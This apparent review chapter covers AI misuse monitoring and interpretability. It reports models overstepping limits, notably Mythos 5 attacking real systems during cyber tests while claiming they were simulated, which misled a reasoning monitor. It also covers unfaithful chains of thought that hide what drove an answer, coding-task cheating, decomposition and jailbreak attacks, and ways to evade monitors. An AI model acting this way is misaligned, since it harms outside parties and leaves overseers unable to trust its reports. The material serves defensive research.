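The stateful monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier. But its advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic is very large, and harmful requests to a real chatbot are probably much rarer than one in 100. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, automatic blocking would wrongly refuse 147,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations. These results support using the monitor to choose cases for further review, but not to block requests automatically.

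Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions, using 1,159 user IDs and with full access to the scores and groups. They found two main weaknesses. A single attack could be spread over several neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, and ambiguous conversations could stay in a group too long and cause false alarms. The final version checks several related groups together and keeps only the most suspicious entries.

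The red-teaming also showed that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, although it was not designed to. Attackers tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak after switching accounts, so the second model could read several versions side by side.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) built a similar monitor to test whether it could stop automated trial and error (*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*). It reduced the success rate of one existing attack from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%. However, attacks designed with the monitor in mind succeeded almost every time, and some could get harmless users blocked.

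Their monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless traffic when there was no attack, compared with 0.35% for the ordinary classifier. Once it classifies a group as harmful, it blocks every later request that falls into that group, including those from people unconnected to the attack. Sabolić and colleagues used general-purpose models with written instructions, so classifiers trained for the task might do better. Monitors that connect requests by something other than similar meaning may not have the same weaknesses.

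### Raising the alarm at the right time

A monitor may detect a harmful goal split across several requests but raise the alarm at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on a benchmark of about 6,200 AI agent transcripts. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into between three and thirteen innocent-looking sub-requests within one conversation. The benchmark marks a "harm window" from the agent's first commitment to a harmful step until it carries out the overall goal. An alarm counts as well timed only if it comes within this window.

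These are the results for four set-ups that used the same language model, with false-positive rates of at most 10%:

| What the monitor judged | AUROC | Catch rate | First alarm in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| All messages so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in light of all messages | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotations selected from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

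The monitor with the highest AUROC had the worst timing. Most mistimed alarms came too early, often while the agent was doing preparatory work that caused no direct harm. Some operators might welcome an early warning, but blocking then would also interrupt people whose next request would have been innocent. Of 21 early alarms that Pramod and colleagues inspected, one came before the conversation contained anything harmful.

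Judging the agent's actions also works when the hostile instruction comes from an outsider, for example in an email the agent reads. The third set-up in the table had an AUROC of 0.985 for such attacks, while the one that judged all messages scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

On most models, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step. For live blocking, these are false alarms because the agent has already prevented the harm. If a monitor keeps a record of each user, noting the request might still be useful, since someone who gets a refusal may try again elsewhere.

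### Cases that developers have reported

Developers have confirmed in reports that real attackers divide up their work. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets. According to a summary by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the attackers' software split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, such as mapping a system or checking login details. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

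In another case, the individual requests may have been harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to Anthropic, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The average of roughly 670 exchanges per account would be unremarkable for a busy programmer. The companies also had more than twice as many accounts as the attacker in the earlier example would need if each account were banned after ten flags.

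Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copied by around 90% to 99%. This is the company's own estimate, and it presumably leaves out any copying that Anthropic has not recognised.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks to fraud. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and it could not include operations it never noticed. Reports like this therefore do not show how often monitors miss an attack spread over many requests.

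### New accounts and other providers

A monitor that keeps a separate record for each user loses track of an attacker who opens a new account. Isak and Dressman suggest connecting accounts through details that are harder to change, such as payment methods, devices and internet addresses. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that comparing the content of requests can also help, though this works only if the attacker's requests remain similar enough to group.

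*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) suggests that better analysis of the requests cannot fully solve this problem. In its evaluation of 91 tasks, the defender could not tell which users were pooling their answers. Even an ideal defender could not keep both attack success and wrongful refusals low when attackers could retry and learn from the results. The paper concludes that effective protection needs either independent evidence connecting the accounts or a real cost for new identities and retries.

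Attacks that switch between providers are even harder to detect. An attacker could use one company's model for some tasks, another's for the rest, and an open-weight model on their own computer to combine the answers. Each company would then have only part of the evidence. Isak and Dressman expect attacks to succeed more often if each task goes to the model that is worst at recognising that part of the harm, though they did not test this. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate. This may help with known attackers, but a shared live monitor would require much more sharing.

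### How long to keep data, and whose

An attacker may go unnoticed by spreading requests over a longer period than the monitor keeps its records. The Blacklight paper suggests clearing these records every day or two, and Anthropic by default keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days. Keeping everything for years would help catch slower attacks, but it would also expose far more private conversations if someone stole or misused the data.

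How much privacy users lose depends on what the monitor stores. The 2019 monitor stores encodings instead of images, partly for privacy, and Blacklight's hashes are hard to turn back into pictures. Magnet needs to keep only a list of components for each user, but the list is useful only if it is kept over time. Monitors that use a language model to read related requests together have to keep the text, which can include medical questions, business plans and other private information.

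Comparing accounts can also bring a user under suspicion for what other people have written. Someone who asks a normal question about network security might have it reviewed alongside an attacker's messages. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as a form of surveillance and warn that high AUROCs do not show that the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

Verifying identities would make it harder to open thousands of accounts, but it would also end anonymity for people with good reasons to want it. A journalist's source may not want to give a chatbot company a passport or a credit card, and some people have neither.

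## How do explainability tools help diagnose a failure or an attack?

An alarm shows that something went wrong, but repairing a system usually requires knowing why. If a chatbot gave someone instructions for making a toxic gas, the input classifier may not have been trained on similar questions, a cover story may have led the model to answer, or someone may have tampered with the training data. Each cause needs a different repair. Explainability tools help an investigator decide which cause to suspect. The investigator can then change only that factor and check whether the system behaves differently.

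### Dividing a score among the words

Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.9 to a gardener's message, "How do I kill my neighbour's ivy?", and blocks it. The investigator suspects the words "kill" and "neighbour's", and scores the message again with one or both of them blanked out:

| Suspect words left in the message | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| "kill" | 0.3 |
| "neighbour's" | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

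Blanking out "kill" lowers the full score by 0.7, and blanking out "neighbour's" lowers it by 0.6. These drops add up to 1.3, but the two words together raise the score by only 0.8. The sum is too high because it counts the effect of the combination twice.

The Shapley value avoids this. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the members. Applied to a model, it adds the features of an input in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score when it arrives:

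φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum covers every set S of features without i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Two words can be added in two orders, and a word's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in each. "Kill" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its value is 0.45. "Neighbour's" adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.35. The values now add up to 0.8.

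The Shapley values also hide the interaction between the two words, which the table shows clearly. Neither word has much effect alone. Their combination contributes 0.5 of the 0.8, and the Shapley values split that 0.5 equally between them. An investigator who saw only the two values might try to make the monitor less sensitive to "kill", but adding harmless training examples that contain both words would probably be a better repair. Scoring a few new messages about neighbours' weeds and wasps would help to check the diagnosis before any retraining.

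Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of features, which means more than a million scores for a 20-word message. Software usually estimates the values instead, by sampling some of the orders in which the words can be added. The investigator also has to decide what should replace a missing word, because a blank may be unusual enough to affect the score.

Integrated gradients is cheaper but requires access to the model's internal calculations. It moves in small steps from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the real input x. At each step it measures how sensitive the output F is to each part of the input:

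IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Like Shapley values, these scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") needs only the model's outputs, so a company can use it on someone else's model through an API. It makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that formula are the attribution scores, and they describe the model's behaviour only near that one input. None of these methods guarantees that its scores reflect how the model actually produced its output, so an investigator needs further evidence before acting on them.

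### X-ray models that relied on the wrong clues

In one case from the COVID-19 pandemic, an attribution led to a proper test. In 2020, several groups published models that seemed to detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models the same way to find out what they had learned.

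One of their datasets had 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19, all from one US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the diagnosis. The models did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain.

The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in them. They made this change because X-rays chosen for publication may show clearer signs of disease than those of typical patients, which could have explained the drop. The drop also remained when they tried simpler models.

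Saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images, suggested another cause. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the markers that radiographers use to label the left or right side of the body. These markers looked different in the two sources. The maps also highlighted the edges of the images and arrows that people had drawn on the published images.

To test this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and a marker typical of the others lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the disturbance from pasting something into an X-ray does not fully explain the result. Moving the shoulder area to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the models used the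 patient's position too.

Collecting all the images from similar sources was not enough to fix the problem. Models that DeGrave and colleagues trained only on images from the Spanish region also did much worse elsewhere. Some misleading clues, such as the patient's position, were common to both datasets, so a test at a second hospital would not necessarily expose them. DeGrave and colleagues recommended collecting and processing training images the way a system's future users would.

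Later researchers checked the data itself for misleading clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each look for one kind of clue. Using these models, the researchers found that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but they found no such clues in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

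### Sparse autoencoders

Feature attribution can show which words in a prompt affected a language model's answer, but not how the model processed them. An investigator has to look at the model's activations to find that out. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help when the investigator lacks the labelled examples that a probe needs.

An SAE rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large collection. A feature here is a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to one concept. As *BLOCK-EM* (2026) sets out, an encoder converts the list of activations h into a list of feature strengths z, none of them negative. A decoder then uses the strengths to reconstruct the activations:

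ĥ = b + Σₖ zₖdₖ

Here dₖ is the direction for feature k, and b is a constant. A common version of the training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

For example, suppose a model had only two activations, 3 and 4, and the SAE had three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could reconstruct the activations exactly by using the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, a total of 7, or by using only the third at strength 5. The second term favours using only the third direction because the total strength is lower.

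Training does not name the features, so a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label. That label is only a guess about what the feature does until someone tests it.

### Tracing malicious answers to a "persona"

The best-known diagnosis with SAEs concerned a fault called emergent misalignment. Researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They investigated the cause by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning:

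1. They gave both versions 44 test questions and recorded the strengths of 2.1 million SAE features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original model, to see whether this caused malicious answers. For the most promising features, they also subtracted the direction from the activations of the fine-tuned models, to see whether this prevented them.
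4. They interpreted the features that had the largest effects by reading the texts that activated them most strongly.

An increase in step 2 could be a side effect of the training. Steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction, tests whether the feature influences the answers. Steering too strongly makes a model incoherent, so Wang and colleagues limited the strength to keep incoherent answers at 10% or less.

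Wang and colleagues identified ten features. The most effective was strongly active in quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features related to sarcasm. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text, and that later training on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give it.

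Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature caused factual errors.

The models were easy to repair. After 35 training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of the answers from a model fine-tuned on insecure code were still malicious. With 35 steps on correct health advice instead, 0.5% were. However, an operator could have tried this repair without knowing anything about the features.

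The toxic persona feature was more useful as an early warning. It grew substantially stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the fine-tuned model still gave no malicious answers in the tests. Such answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also stronger in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, even though it gave no malicious answers to the standard questions. A check like this could help a company if an attacker has poisoned its fine-tuning data with examples that look innocent.

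Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it with a fixed set of questions, and were comparing models before and after a short period of training. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An investigator might have recognised these features, but would have needed a way to elicit the misbehaviour before testing whether the features caused it.

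Later work supports the general explanation but also shows how many features an investigator may have to sort through. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a manual review of the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most seemed unrelated to misbehaviour and instead reflected things such as prompt structure. But in every model, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, while those for refusal, crisis response and empathetic language became weaker.

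*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines whether fine-tuning creates the persona. The researchers identified the relevant part of the activations before any harmful fine-tuning and compared its effects with those of random controls. Their results favour the view that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model.

### Attribution graphs

An SAE can show which features were active but not how one led to another. Wang and colleagues think that explaining how their features interact may require studying the model's circuits, the connections through which features affect one another.

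An attribution graph maps these connections for a single prompt. Researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable approximation, built from features much like those of an SAE. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the answer. They remove the weakest connections to make the graph readable, and add nodes for whatever the approximation doesn't reproduce.

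Such a graph could explain the jailbreak in the earlier example, where a visitor posed as the quizmaster and the museum's quiz chatbot revealed the secret answers. Suppose the graph contains a feature for "claims to run the quiz" with a strength of 4, and its connection to a feature for "authorised request" has a weight of 0.5. The first feature then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the second. The visitor's polite tone contributes another 0.2, for a total of 2.2.

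The "authorised request" feature has a strength of 2.2 and a weight of 1.5 towards revealing the answers, so it contributes 3.3. A feature for the instruction to keep them secret contributes −2. The sum is 1.3, so the model reveals them. Without the claim to run the quiz, the "authorised request" feature would have a strength of only 0.2 and would contribute 0.3. The sum would be −1.7, and the model would refuse.

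This gives the investigator a prediction to test. They can turn off the "claims to run the quiz" feature in the original model and see whether it refuses. If it refuses, the operator could train the model to ignore unverified claims of authority, or stop giving the model the answers. If the original model still reveals the answers, the graph is missing something important, perhaps because the approximation was poor. A successful test would still explain only one conversation, and another visitor's trick might work through different features.

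### Simpler methods against sparse autoencoders

Building an SAE takes a lot of work, and simpler tools often do at least as well. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes did better and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

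That test favoured probes in one respect, because the researchers knew exactly what they wanted to detect. Wang and colleagues were looking for an unknown cause, and they report making faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods. However, this was their experience on one project, not a controlled comparison.

Other evidence suggests that simple methods can help with diagnosis too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to look for misleading correlations in data, like the X-ray markers, and to find poor-quality datasets. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. The researchers do not rule out that SAEs are better at other tasks. An operator should therefore try a simple method first, and ask anyone selling a more elaborate one how it compares.

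In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. It now aims to solve specific safety problems and measure its progress with experiments.

### Reading individual neurons

In October 2026, the case for SAEs faced a different kind of challenge. Researchers had turned to SAEs because many neurons, the basic units of a network that each produce a single number, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts.

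Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped to establish this view but now thinks it was largely mistaken. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most of the seemingly unrelated things a neuron responds to are in fact related. For example, one neuron first learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". When positive and negative activations are counted separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. These shares depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job, so Cammarata warns against relying on the exact numbers. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical evidence.

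*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what each neuron contributes to the answer as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but it contributes the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

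An investigator can examine a model's neurons without first training an SAE. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Selected neurons also detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Like the earlier result for SAEs, this gives an operator little reason to replace a probe.

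Some researchers are much less impressed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the top models.

Even if single neurons are readable, an investigator may have to read many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed was about 20 times as high in the largest model, because it has far more neurons.

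### Investigating real incidents in 2026

AI companies now use these tools to investigate their own models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE features with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards more immediately useful work, including forensic investigations. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

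Anthropic's September 2026 assessment gives the fullest public account of such an investigation. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. No outsider had attacked the models. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

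The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic had taken this largely at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. That diagnosis mattered because isolating the tests properly would be enough to fix an honest mistake, but reckless behaviour would also call for changes to the model.

To check whether the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real, Anthropic first showed each result from the incident, out of context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. They classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

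Anthropic then used resampling, in which it edited the record up to a chosen point and restarted the model from there. In runs restarted near the point where the model committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share whose reasoning acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But the share that took actions outside the test environment stayed at around 45%. When the edited record included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route.

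The timing of instructions also had a large effect. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were part of the exercise. The model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% if one turn came in between, and 40% if three did. It never stopped without a reminder. This suggests that the model's recent activity tended to keep it going. A developer could use this to decide when to repeat safety instructions during a long task, although a reminder might work less well once the model has seen it many times.

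Anthropic also examined the model's activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a set of activations in writing. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word.

The NLA descriptions and the T-lens both gave hints that the model was less certain internally that the environment was simulated than its reasoning suggested. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model reasoned that the environment was simulated, the NLA description described it as real. The T-lens found signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

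These results are hard to interpret because NLAs can produce made-up content. Anthropic also notes that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe what the model was writing. It concluded that the internal evidence only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements did not match its internal state.

Comparisons with a control are more convincing. When Anthropic questioned another model from the incidents, the model gave 210 answers in which it said it would not attack real targets but then carried on with the task. NLA descriptions suggested rationalisation in 10 of these (under 5%). Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in the control answers, where the model recognised that its targets were real and stopped. However, a monitor based on these descriptions would miss most of the answers in which the model carried on.

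Anthropic places most trust in a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience with them. That trust is a weak basis for this diagnosis, since the dispute is about whether the written reasoning was reliable. The resampling results avoid this problem because they compare what the model did under different conditions.

The investigation did not find a single root cause in the model's training, but Anthropic found that adding more training exercises on safe behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Better isolation alone may not fix the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

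The September investigation also exposed a fault in one of Anthropic's monitors. When the company replayed the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated.

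## When do explanations mislead the people who rely on them?

Explanations can mislead people in the same way that Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor that accepted it without checking. An explanation is plausible if it fits what a person expects, and faithful if it reflects what caused the output. Someone who sees only the explanation can judge whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. Suppose a saliency map of a chest X-ray highlights the lungs. A doctor would find that reassuring, because doctors look at the lungs too, but an unfaithful map could highlight them even if the model had relied on a marker in the corner of the image.

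### Saliency maps of untrained networks

One way to test a saliency map is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks memorised the wrong labels and could only guess on new images. A faithful map should change a great deal in both tests.

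Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel, passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that ignores negative contributions, failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many of the weights were random.

Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several parts of the network had been given random weights, but the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched the original ones. The method multiplies its scores by the difference between the image and a baseline, so features of the image tend to appear in the map.

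Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that marks outlines and needs no trained model. Its output looked much like some of the saliency maps. A map that traces the bird is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on the bird to classify the image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these tests depend on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. An operator should therefore run these tests on their own model and data before trusting or rejecting a method.

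### Two models with the same explanation

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies to a whole family of methods. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular tool that estimates Shapley values. These methods have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline.
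- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

These two properties sound desirable, but together they can hide whether a change would help or hurt the person affected. Suppose a loan model adds a score for income to a score for debts. The applicant earns £40,000, and the baseline is an income of zero, which scores 0. In model A, the income score rises steadily to 0.2 at £40,000 and continues to rise. In model B, it rises to 0.3 at £30,000, falls to 0.2 at £40,000 and continues to fall. The two properties require income's attribution to be 0.2 in both models. A pay rise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but they cannot tell from the attribution which model the lender uses.

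Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Choose a feature, a range around its current value, and two ways in which the output might respond within that range. Any test that tries to tell the two apart from the attributions alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity here is the lowest probability, across all models with the first behaviour, that the test correctly identifies that behaviour. Sensitivity is the equivalent for the second behaviour. No such test can guarantee a better combination of the two than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

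The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously near the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that behave as described within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The proof works much like model B, because changing the function outside the range can produce any attribution without changing the function inside it.

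This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and whether increasing or decreasing the feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME, which depend only on the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on tables. On images, every method was close to guessing. But the image tests measured the effects of single pixels, and an investigator usually wants to know about something larger, such as a marker.

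### Questions that attributions can answer

The theorem does not apply to every question. If the model is linear, all the methods tested recover its behaviour exactly. Plain gradients also give the right answer about sufficiently small changes, although SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even for these.

A more general solution for anyone who can run the model is to change the feature and see what happens to the output. If 5% of the possible changes to a feature noticeably affect the output, 45 random changes will include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking whether a model responds to a 10-pixel watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, would take about 20,000 runs if the output cannot change too abruptly. That is feasible for a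 small image classifier but expensive for a large language model.

Explanations can also mislead when features rise and fall together. Suppose income and rent are closely related, and two loan models are equally accurate, one relying mainly on income and the other mainly on rent. If the lender retrains and gets the other model, a faithful ranking of the features will change, while a ranking that stays the same will be wrong for one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases. Leaving the two features tied avoids the contradiction. A new "main reason" after retraining may therefore be weak evidence that the model's decisions have changed.

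### What models leave out of their written reasoning

Language models can explain themselves in fluent prose, so plausible explanations are easy to get. Researchers often test their faithfulness by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. If the model switches to B, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
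4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge what changed their answers. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The unfaithful explanations also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

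Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Hints that gave the user's opinion had one of the lowest rates, 53.9%, which is worrying for anyone who uses a chatbot to check their own judgement.

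A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but final answers are usually much shorter and omit a lot for other reasons. Either way, someone who sees only the answer gets a much less complete explanation.

The exact percentages depend on the test. Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Reasoning models seem more faithful than ordinary ones, but a reader still cannot assume that an explanation includes everything important.

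Similar problems occur without planted hints, which are somewhat artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the contradiction suggests that something other than the arguments determined the answers. Reasoning models did better on this test too, but were not entirely faithful.

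Training can produce a model that never mentions the real reason for its answers. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Gemma model to exploit hints while making up other reasoning. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned a hint.

### Whether the written steps affect the answer

A chain of thought can also mislead if the model would have given the same answer without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by inserting errors into the reasoning and measuring their effect on what follows. It finds that the influence of the written steps depends on the task's difficulty, so evidence that a model follows its reasoning on one kind of task may not apply to another.

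*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which each intervention should produce a specific answer if the model uses the step it wrote. Suppose a model writes that 12 − 5 = 7 and then doubles the result to get 14. If a researcher changes the model's internal representation of the 7 to an 8, the answer should become 16. An answer of 16 is good evidence that the model used that step, but any other wrong answer may only mean that the change damaged the model.

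Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought may reveal dangerous behaviour even if it is an incomplete account of the model's computation.

### Features that differ between sparse autoencoders

An investigator who reads activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might see different features if the SAE were retrained from different random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only those values between training runs. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a sensible label does not show that a feature would appear again. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, rather than as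 a complete list of what the model uses.

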